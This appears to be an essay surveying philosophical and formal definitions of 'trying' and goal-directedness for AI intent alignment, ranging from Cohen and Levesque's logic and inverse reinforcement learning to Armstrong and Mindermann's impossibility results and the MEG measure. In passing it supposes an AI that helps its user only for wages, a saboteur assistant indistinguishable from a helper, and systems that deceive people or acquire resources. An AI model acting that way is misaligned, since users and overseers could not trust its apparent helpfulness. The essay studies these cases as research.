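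Yaffe's account looks harder to reconcile with Bratman's player, who tries to hit target 1 without intending to hit it. The two are compatible only if an intention to try, or to hit a target if possible, can commit the player, in Yaffe's sense, to hitting target 1. Settling that requires a more exact account of what it is for an intention to commit someone to something, and a formal definition would need one too.

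### Torpedoes, cats and missing mice

All these theories start from a mind. A separate tradition tried to define purpose from behaviour, partly so that the definition would cover machines. It began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on predicting the paths of enemy aircraft.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admit that this is vague, but they don't think it makes every machine purposeful. A clock has a purpose for its designer, but its movement isn't directed towards any final state. A gun isn't purposeful either, since it can be fired at random. They do count a target-seeking torpedo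 as purposeful, because it corrects its course using signals from the target.

In this kind of correction, called *negative feedback*, the gap between the object and the goal controls what the object does next. Negative feedback also explains some failures. A machine chasing a moving light may turn too far, overcorrect, and swing more widely each time until it misses the light. The essay compares this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake increasingly as they lift a glass to their lips.

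Later writers turned the idea into a more exact theory, which *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises in two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is *persistent* if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon finds its prey from anywhere in the field and changes course when the prey runs. Neither condition mentions minds or purposes, so they seem to be what a formal definition needs. They also don't depend on the designer's intentions, so a weapon could be directed at innocent people even if its maker intended otherwise.

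But both conditions describe systems that succeed. People have searched for the fountain of youth, which sent them no signals and which nobody ever reached by any route. The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole with no mouse inside. The cat's crouching is consistent with being after a mouse or a bird, so the crouching alone can't make it true that the cat is after a mouse.

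The natural repair is to look at what the cat would have done:

the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, were a mouse to appear, the cat would catch it, adjusting to whatever the mouse did.

Tugby argues that this repair runs into the same difficulties as attempts to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen under certain conditions. Philosophers have named three kinds of counterexample to those definitions, and each has a counterpart for goals.

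| Counterexample | For a disposition | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| *Fink*: the test itself removes the property | A device cuts the power the instant a conductor touches a live wire | The cat's owner produces some salmon the instant a mouse appears, and the cat loses interest in mice |
| *Antidote*: something outside blocks the result | Boron rods stop a pile of uranium from starting a chain reaction | Strange shadows confuse a bird of prey, which only ever wounds what it means to kill |
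| *Mimicker*: the result would occur without the property | A tough foam dish would break if struck, because a neighbour who hates the noise would rip it up | The cat would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't waiting for cream |

In the first two rows the definition misses a goal that the animal has, and in the third it attributes a goal that the animal lacks. Critics of the behavioural theory had identified some of these cases at least a decade before philosophers debating dispositions did. One critic imagined a man who really wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

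Adding "unless something gets in the way" to the definition would require saying what counts as getting in the way. Nobody can list every obstacle, because endlessly many things could stop a cat from catching a mouse. And if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the catch, then it is trivially true that the cat would catch the mouse unless there was an obstacle.

A more promising suggestion is that a thing has a disposition if it would produce the result in a suitable proportion of the relevant situations. One exception, such as the owner who brings salmon, would then not rule out the disposition. This is similar to saying that a mouse is seeking cheese because it reaches it eight times in ten. Someone still has to choose the situations and the proportion, and Tugby notes that critics have called this version trivial too.

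Tugby doesn't claim to have shown that every such definition must fail, but he recommends taking seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property that can't be reduced to anything simpler. This property would explain what the cat would do in various situations, and those facts would be evidence of the property but wouldn't constitute it. That may be right, but it gives no formula for computing A's goals from a description of A.

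Another response is that the cat has an internal representation of a mouse, which determines its goal whether or not a mouse is there. Tugby objects that very simple goal-directed systems can hardly contain such representations. This objection is weaker for intent alignment, which on Carlsmith's reading already requires A to have something like a hypothesis about what H wants.

### A logic for keeping a goal

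In 1990, the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque published an early formal theory of intention for artificial agents in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They drew on Bratman's idea that an intention is something an agent sticks to. They wanted a specification that engineers could follow, and other researchers used the theory in industrial robotics and in software for teams of agents.

Their logic describes an agent by two sets of possible histories of the world. The first contains every history compatible with the agent's beliefs. The second contains the histories the agent has chosen, all of which come from the first set. BEL(A, p) means that p is true throughout the first set, and GOAL(A, p) means that p is true throughout the second. A therefore has as a GOAL everything it believes will happen, including tomorrow's sunrise, so GOAL on its own is not the ordinary notion of a goal.

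Cohen and Levesque get closer with the *persistent goal*, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out in full:

P-GOAL(A, p) = GOAL(A, LATER p) ∧ BEL(A, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(A, p) ∨ BEL(A, □¬p), ¬GOAL(A, LATER p))

LATER p means p is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬p means p will never be true. BEFORE(q, r) means that if r comes true, q comes true first. Suppose p is "H has apples". The formula then means that A has chosen a future in which H gets apples, believes H has none yet, and will not give up this goal until it believes either that H has them or that H never will.

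An intention to perform an action is then a persistent goal to have performed it immediately after believing that one was about to. The belief requirement excludes some accidents, since an action that surprises the agent doesn't fulfil the intention. It doesn't obviously exclude Davidson's climber. Suppose he has decided to let go in a minute's time, and the decision unnerves him. He feels his fingers opening, believes that he is about to let go, and does. The definition excludes this case only if the slip doesn't count as something he did, and whether it counts is what a theory of action is supposed to explain.

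The best-known criticism, by the computer scientist Munindar Singh, concerns a theorem about persistent goals. According to the theorem, A's persistent goal will eventually come true if A never wrongly believes that it has come true and doesn't conclude that it is impossible before giving it up. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, so A must eventually drop this one. A may do so only on believing that the goal has come true or that it is impossible. Since the theorem assumes that A doesn't conclude it is impossible, A must come to believe that it has come true, and A is never wrong about that.

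Singh replied with what he called his favourite implausible proposition, that Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh can adopt this as a persistent goal, never believe it is impossible and never be mistaken about whether it has happened. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know about the goal.

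Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) repair the theorem in a shorter paper also called *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. They add the assumption that agents don't put off acting forever, which deals with Kohl. But the definition of a persistent goal still doesn't mention acting, so an agent can have one for years before it starts trying.

The same definition can also make A too stubborn. Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) calls an agent "fanatically committed" if it gives up a goal only when the goal is achieved or impossible. If A is fanatically committed to getting H apples, A will keep trying to get them after H has changed their mind. Cohen and Levesque also define a *relativised* commitment, which the agent may drop when it stops believing some further condition. A could be committed to getting apples relative to H's wanting them. This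 is much closer to what Christiano had in mind, and it raises the question of why A has the goal.

### Working for paperclips

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that Christiano's definition covers two very different arrangements. In one, A does what H wants because they are trading. Barnett's example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips, does a job well for H in return for a wage, and spends the money on paperclips. In the other, A does what H wants because it shares H's values.

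The hired AI is trying to do what H wants as a means to something else. Its helpfulness depends on conditions that have nothing to do with H's welfare, such as whether H can pay and whether theft would be easier. Barnett finds this encouraging because it lowers the standard designers have to meet. Matching an AI's values to a person's almost perfectly might be extremely hard, whereas trade needs only laws and institutions that make it worthwhile for both sides. He thinks even much more intelligent systems would often find that trade serves them better than conflict. His opponents expect that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no more need to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants.

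Whoever is right, an operator needs to know whether an AI has H's values or is working for wages, but the two kinds of AI may behave identically as long as the wages continue.

Christiano's assistant gets oranges as a means to serving H, which is its end. The AI that shares H's values may instead want oranges for their own sake, as the orange fanatic did. The hired AI gets oranges to serve H, but it serves H as a means to some further end. A definition that recorded only that each was "trying to get H oranges" would treat all three alike.

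### Five cases for a definition to get right

These disputes leave five cases that can serve as tests of a formal definition.

| Test | Case | Answer the definition should give |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A mouse runs for the cheese and slips on the ice every time | It is trying to get the cheese |
| False belief | A buys apples for H, who in fact prefers oranges | A is trying to do what H wants |
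| Absent goal | A mouse searches a maze from which someone has removed the cheese | It is trying to find cheese |
| Deviant cause | A mouse gets so excited by the smell that it falls and slides into the cheese | It is not trying to slide |
| Means and ends | A paperclip-maker keeps H's accounts for a wage | It is trying to do what H wants, but only as a means |

Davidson's theory handles failure, false belief and absent goals well, because a desire can go unsatisfied, a belief can be wrong and neither needs its object to exist. This explanation assumes that the agent has beliefs and desires. Cohen and Levesque make the same assumption when they take the two sets of histories as given. Their logic provides no way to find those sets for a particular machine. The behavioural theory assumes much less but has the most trouble explaining the mouse in the empty maze.

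A definition for AI systems therefore has to specify how to identify a system's beliefs and goals, as well as pass the tests. Under Dennett's intentional stance, these would be the beliefs and goals that best predict what the system does. In definitions based on causal models, a system's intentions are determined by how its decisions depend on their expected effects.

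## Why does almost any behaviour fit some goal?

Every behaviour maximises some utility function. Looking for such a function is a natural way to find out what a system is trying to do, but finding one doesn't show that the system has a goal. Rohin Shah used this point against a popular argument that very capable AI systems are bound to pursue goals.

### The twitching robot

Imagine a robot whose motors take their commands from a random number generator. It twitches, and nobody would say that it is trying to do anything. Now let a history *h* be everything the robot has observed and done so far, and define

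U(h, a) = 1 if the robot's policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The twitching robot scores 1 at every step. A robot that behaved differently would score 0 at least once, so the twitching robot maximises U perfectly. If it breaks down after a week, U gives a score of 1 for breaking down at exactly that moment.

Adding up the scores step by step goes wrong if a system's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose a mouse's policy leads it into a deadly trap on its third move. Following the policy earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A mouse that dodged the trap and then followed the policy for seven more moves would earn 1 + 1 + 0 + 7 = 9, so dodging would score higher under U. We can fix this by giving a mouse nothing more once it departs from the policy, which leaves the dodger with 2. A simpler version scores whole histories, giving 1 to those the policy would produce and 0 to the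 rest.

U adds no information to the policy, because writing U down requires already knowing what the robot does. Shah points out that the robot could even contain an excellent model of the future, as long as the model did not influence its twitches. In that sense, a system could be intelligent without having goals.

### What coherence theorems establish

The argument Shah was attacking starts from *coherence arguments*, which show that an agent whose choices are inconsistent can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Suppose A prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap A's apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. A then has an apple again but is three pence poorer. A superintelligent system presumably wouldn't let anyone exploit it this way, so it should have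 consistent preferences, and an agent with consistent preferences acts as a utility maximiser.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem behind the last step. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as an even chance of an apple or a cherry. If an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy a few conditions, one of which excludes circles like A's, then there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

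Σ L(o) × u(o) > Σ M(o) × u(o),

where L(o) and M(o) are the probabilities of outcome *o* in each lottery.

Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to summarise choices. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but a ranked list of the ten captures a consistent agent's choice in every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over the same outcomes, and the theorem shows that ten numbers are enough to summarise the agent's choices between them.

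The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences, so it can't show that the twitching robot has any. It also leaves open what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the fruit and money A ends up with, A's trades were foolish. If an outcome is a whole history, having an apple after three trades is different from having kept it all along, and A may prefer the history with more trading. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes more generally that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

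On Vanessa Kosoy's more modest reading, the coherence arguments show that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Shah does not dispute this. Even the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes is controversial, though a critic of the post *There are no coherence theorems* replied that anyone who rejects this assumption needs a more compelling argument.

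### Would training remove the strange goals?

Defenders of the coherence argument have a good reply, based on how AI systems are trained. Developers often grade a system on its later results. A system that trades in circles gets worse grades, so training pushes it to stop. Natural selection did something similar to animals, which mostly behave in daily life as if they had ranked their desires. A system could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but this kind of training would remove that preference. One defender cites the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about every local decision would have been too incoherent to carry it out.

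Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments give a reason to expect goals. A system that already has some goals might tend to get rid of habits that interfere with them. A table listing what to do after every possible history would also be larger than the universe, so a real system has to follow some shorter rule. But a short rule need not involve a goal, since "twitch at random" is also very short.

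Training makes it plausible that powerful systems will care about results, and Shah himself thinks people are likely to build goal-directed ones. But that evidence comes from training, and we can't infer anything about a system's aims from the theorem until something else has established that the system cares about outcomes. The appeal to training also does little to help define trying. H needs to know which outcomes A cares about, and the function that gives 1 to whatever A does still fits A's behaviour perfectly.

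### Many rewards for one mouse

Engineers face the same problem when they try to infer goals from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the policy and looks for the reward function, which reverses the usual training process. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and described all the reward functions under which it would be optimal. They found there are typically a great many.

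Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and always goes to it. Let c be its reward for getting cheese and n its reward for getting none. Going to the cheese is optimal whenever

c ≥ n.

The mouse might therefore have c = 1 and n = −1, c = 100 and n = 99, or c = n = 0. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so this function is always a possible answer. The same is true of any other constant reward function.

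Ng and Russell addressed this by picking the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives c = 1 and n = −1, which makes c − n as large as possible. The answer is sensible, but it depends on a rule the engineers added as well as on what the mouse did.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward, like changing the units, leaves the mouse's preferences the same. More evidence can also remove some of it, and mistakes are surprisingly useful. A perfect mouse shows only that it ranks cheese above no cheese, or is indifferent. A common model of imperfect choice makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value. Under that model, a mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 reveals how much better it considers that action:

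value of cheese − value of no cheese = ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, which produces choices of this kind. They prove that an observer can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by seeing the agent act on that same reward in sufficiently different environments.

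*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour in a fixed environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by *potential shaping*, or only in events that never occur. Potential shaping gives each state a number and adds any change in that number to the reward. For example, a mouse might gain 0.5 whenever it enters a certain corridor and lose 0.5 whenever it leaves. The gain and loss cancel on any route through the corridor, so they don't affect which route is best.

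Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, note that rewards which explain the same behaviour may recommend different behaviour in a new setting. They propose a rule for choosing an "average" response. That could be a good way to copy an expert, but an average over possible goals needn't be anything the expert was trying to achieve. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish imitating a demonstrator from learning the demonstrator's intentions. An engineer who only wants to imitate can use the wrong reward if it produces the right behaviour, but someone who wants to know the intentions needs the right reward.

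### A mouse that fails to avoid cheese

So far the observer has assumed that the mouse is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will find a completely accurate model of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences. Most methods assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but psychologists have found that people often don't behave that way.

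Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without assuming how rational the agent is. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the agent's intelligence, biases and mistakes, but the observer sees only the policy π. Inferring the planner and reward from π is like inferring two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, or −3 and −4. At least four pairs of planner and reward fit the behaviour of the mouse that always goes to the cheese.

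| Planner | Reward | What the mouse would be trying to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: chooses the action with the highest reward | Cheese +1, no cheese −1 | Get the cheese | Goes to the cheese |
| Anti-rational: chooses the action with the lowest reward | Cheese −1, no cheese +1 | Avoid the cheese, without ever succeeding | Goes to the cheese |
| Indifferent: heads for the cheese whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Goes to the cheese |
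| Greedy: chooses the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving towards the cheese, 0 for any other move | Make that move, whether or not it gets any cheese | Goes to the cheese |

The last row uses Shah's reward function again, but the indifferent planner would fit any other reward equally well. This leads to Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function.

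Watching the mouse for longer doesn't help, because all four mice will follow the cheese wherever an experimenter puts it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict every move.

If two theories in physics make exactly the same predictions, it may not matter which is true. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with preferences, where the choice does matter to anyone who wants to act on them. Suppose someone wants to do a mouse a favour and has to decide whether to give it cheese. A correct guess about its tastes is worth +1 to the mouse and a wrong one −1, so a wrong guess leaves it 2 worse off than a correct one. Tossing a coin gives an average of 0, which is 1 less than the best choice, whatever the mouse likes. No other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if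 any reward function is possible, then for every policy there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

The result applies to AI systems as well as to mice and people. An assistant that always helps H could be a competent helper, or it could be a saboteur whose attempts to harm H always end up helping. The assistant's behaviour can't rule out the second explanation, even though nobody would take it seriously.

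### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by their *Kolmogorov complexity* K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy. A slightly longer program can apply p to R to work out the policy, then build a planner that follows this policy and ignores its reward. So for some small constant c,

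K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

A similar argument covers the greedy planner. Reversing the goal takes even less work. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as its negative. Then −p with reward −R produces the same policy as p with R, and a program needs little more than two minus signs to turn one pair into the other:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c.

Simplicity therefore can't tell an agent that wants cheese from one that hates it.

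This is true even of a chess program. "Search for moves that lead to a win" is much shorter than a list of the program's moves in every position, and the indifferent planner can use the short description too. It can contain the entire search, including the aim of winning, and still ignore whatever separate reward it is paired with.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the silly ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how large such effects are, whereas the indifferent planner has no biases to describe. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because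 a reasonable pair that was just as simple as the others would only tie with them.

A more technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is a single symbol, but they would first have to know which pair is the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations such as adding a minus sign are short, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

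People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour) that they can't have learned from observation alone. A definition of trying that relies on behaviour will also need such assumptions.

### What would rule the trivial goals out?

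Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what researchers and philosophers expect of a goal-directed system. Five ideas recurred: a restricted space of goals, explainability, generalisation, far-sightedness and efficiency. The reviewers turned these into tests for a definition of goal-directedness, though they don't endorse them all.

Restricting the space of goals is the most direct way to rule out Shah's function. If utility may depend only on the state of the world, a system can't gain utility just for taking the actions it takes. Another restriction requires the system's actions to affect its expected utility, which excludes constant rewards. Neither restriction excludes the mouse that hates cheese, since having no cheese is an ordinary goal.

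Restricting what counts as a goal may exclude goals people really have. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove that some tasks have no *Markov* reward function, one that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose H wants A to keep the accounts in pounds throughout or in dollars throughout, and doesn't mind which. If the reward scores each entry separately and both options get the highest total, then each entry must score equally well in either currency, so a mixture, which H doesn't want, also gets the highest total. Shah wants to count human well-being as a goal but not "choose actions that begin with the letter A", and admits that he doesn't know how to distinguish such cases in general.

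Explainability requires that a goal explain the system better than a mechanical description does. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals, and suggests asking whether utility maximisation is the best explanation of what a system does. By that standard, "a random number generator connected to some motors" explains the robot much better than a utility function listing every twitch. A constant reward fails because it fits every policy and so predicts none of them. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), likewise gives no credit for predictions no better than chance.

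However, someone has to decide what makes one explanation better than another. It might be more accurate or just easier to use. Explainability alone also can't rule out the explanation that the mouse hates cheese and always does the wrong thing, because this correctly predicts every move. An observer can rule it out by assuming that the mouse is roughly rational, but that is a normative assumption.

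A goal-directed system should also generalise, or adapt when its surroundings change. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habits, which are quick but inflexible, such as the habit of the mouse that always turns right. This test excludes the robot, because its twitches don't respond to anything. It also excludes a version of Shah's function that scores only the histories somebody has seen, because that version predicts nothing about new ones. Researchers apply the same idea when they train a system on a task that two goals fit equally well and then change the task. But the test depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so the fussy cat owner and the other counterexamples to behavioural definitions apply here too. A system may also do badly somewhere new because it is confused, even though its goal hasn't changed.

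Requiring far-sightedness excludes the greedy mouse that gets a reward for each move and never looks beyond the next one. Shimi and colleagues found this requirement almost only in writing about AI alignment, where researchers worry about systems that acquire resources or deceive people because doing so will help them later. The requirement is reasonable when testing for that kind of danger, but it is a poor way to tell whether a system is trying to do something. A mouse reaching for the cheese in front of it is trying to get it, and an assistant that thinks only about what H wants this minute can still be trying to help.

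Efficiency finally rules out the explanation that the mouse hates cheese, because running straight to cheese every time would be the least efficient way to avoid it. Shimi and colleagues distinguish efficiency from the ability to reach a goal at all, and they require only a minimum of that ability. They report the view that a weak chess player may be trying to win just as much as a strong one, but has worse beliefs about the game.

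Even so, an efficiency requirement mixes trying with succeeding, which Christiano wanted to keep separate. A mouse that slips on the ice every time is very inefficient, but it would be odd to conclude that it is hardly trying. The same is true of a *quantilizer*, a system proposed by the researcher Jessica Taylor. It is very inefficient by design, because it chooses at random from, say, the best 10% of actions to avoid the side effects of extreme optimisation. An efficiency test would also classify an incompetent saboteur as a helper, and H might not notice the mistake until the saboteur improved.

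## Can a goal be defined by how well it predicts behaviour?

A utility function can fit everything a system has done without helping anyone predict what it will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief and desire on this difference between fitting and predicting, and AI researchers have since turned versions of it into formulas.

### The lectern that wants to stay put

In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* is a shortcut for things that have a function. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains cogs or a chip, because they assume it will work as designed. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe,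 given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to act on those wants in light of those beliefs.

Dennett holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. On his view, a system has a particular belief if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour, and the same applies to desires.

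By default, the predictor assumes that a system has true beliefs about the things that matter to it and that it has been able to learn about from experience. Attributing a false belief requires a specific explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. A might wrongly believe that H likes apples because A knows that a friend of H said so and that the friend is usually right. These rules about what a system ought to believe and do are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer must bring. They rule out the interpretation that the mouse hates cheese but always runs straight to it, because a rational agent that hated cheese would run the other way.

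Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that even a lectern could count as a rational agent, one that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. Dennett answers that everybody already knew it wouldn't, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

But then whether something has beliefs might depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people's behaviour particle by particle. An Earthling hears Mrs Gardner on the phone to her husband, who is bringing the boss to dinner and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and the Earthling's success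 would look like magic to it. Dennett concludes that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. He says people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective".

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate which stance to take towards a system. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the function it optimises. Every system fits both descriptions, so they compare how well each one predicts the system's behaviour.

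Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line.

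The observer starts with even odds between agent and device. Let M(agent) and M(device) be the probabilities that the two kinds of hypothesis gave to the actions the system then took. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

M(agent) is an average over many possible utility functions. For each one, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. They also average over values of ε, so the observer doesn't need to know how competent the agent is.

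M(device) averages over input-output rules, and it is hard to decide how to weight them. A natural choice is to give more weight to rules with shorter programs. However, a fairly short program can turn any goal into a rule for pursuing it, so a device description is never much longer than the matching agent description. Penalising long computations as well gives less weight to devices that contain a planner. But this penalty doesn't apply to agents' planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily.

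"Agents and Devices" tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were tables giving a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what lay in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the device hypotheses gave its path a probability of e^−18.16 and the agent hypotheses e^−11.31, so the odds in favour of an agent were about 940 to 1. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of a device were over 200 million to 1.

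The calculation also favoured a device when the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues say that describing the triangle as wanting to avoid walls may be tempting, but loses its appeal once one sees the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment shows only that the triangle didn't seem to be after a balloon. The list of goals also mattered in another trial, where the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than devices did, but agents that could change their goal predicted it far better.

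### How MEG works

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures goal-directedness by degree rather than sorting systems into two categories. It scores a policy against a utility function by how much better than random guessing we can predict the system's actions if we assume it optimises that function.

The calculation uses a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. In the mouse's diagram, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the mouse's move. Arrows also run from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese, which determines its utility.

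A utility function alone doesn't predict how a clumsy agent will behave. MacDermott and colleagues therefore take every expected utility that some policy could attain, and for each one they pick the policy with the highest *entropy*, or unpredictability:

H(π) = −E[Σ log π(D | what the system observes before D)],

where the sum runs over the decisions D. These policies make up the *maximum entropy policy set*. The reason for choosing the most random policy is to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does.

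Suppose a mouse gets a utility of +1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and its expected utility is 0.6. It might reach the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side, or it might always reach it on the left and do so with probability 0.6 on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second 0.34. The set contains the first policy, because knowing that the mouse wants cheese gives us no reason to expect it to do better on the left.

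For a single decision, every policy in the set has the form

probability of action d in situation s = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. A negative β favours the worst action. MEG is then the predictive success of the best policy m in the set, minus that of a random guess among n actions:

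MEG(π) = max over m of E[Σ (log m(D | what the system observes before D) − log(1/n))].

The expectation is over what the real system does, and the logarithms are natural ones. For the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the calculation has three steps:

1. The best predictor also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. This requires β = log 2, since e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
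2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, whereas a random guess scores log ½ = −0.69.
3. MEG = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable with infinite β, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

In a *Markov decision process*, a task with several steps where each new situation depends only on the last situation and action, the value of an action includes what it makes possible later. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the final step n:

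Q_n = E[U_n], and before that Q_t = E[U_t + (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q_{t+1})].

The sum runs over the next step's actions. When β is large, the logarithmic term is close to the value of the best action, and when β is smaller, the term allows for mistakes. The predicted probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ). The algorithm compares the expected utility of this predicted policy with that of the real one. It raises β if the real system does better, lowers it if the real system does worse, and repeats. For the single-step mouse, starting from β = 0 and adding the whole gap each time gives β values of 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, approaching log 2. Predictive success has a single peak as β varies, so the search can't settle on a lower peak.

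Often nobody knows which utility function to test. MEG is then the highest score in a class of functions, such as all functions of a chosen set of *target variables*. The algorithm can represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it along with β, but this search may miss the best function, so the resulting score is guaranteed only to be a lower bound on MEG.

### What the theorems establish

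MEG meets several of the requirements for a definition of trying. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because β halves to compensate. Without β, the score would change. Putting +1 and −1 straight into the exponential formula predicts that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.88, while +2 and −2 predict 0.98, so a mouse that always went there would score higher on the doubled function.

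MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG is never below 0, the score of a random policy, and never above the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A mouse that makes ten left-or-right choices can score up to 6.9. They interpret the score as how much evidence there is that a policy is goal-directed and not random, so a longer task allows a higher score. Two systems' scores shouldn't be compared as if they measured strength of desire.

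A third theorem is that a system has zero MEG for any utility it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does changes its expected utility, moving at random is the most random way to achieve that utility, so the set contains only the random policy.

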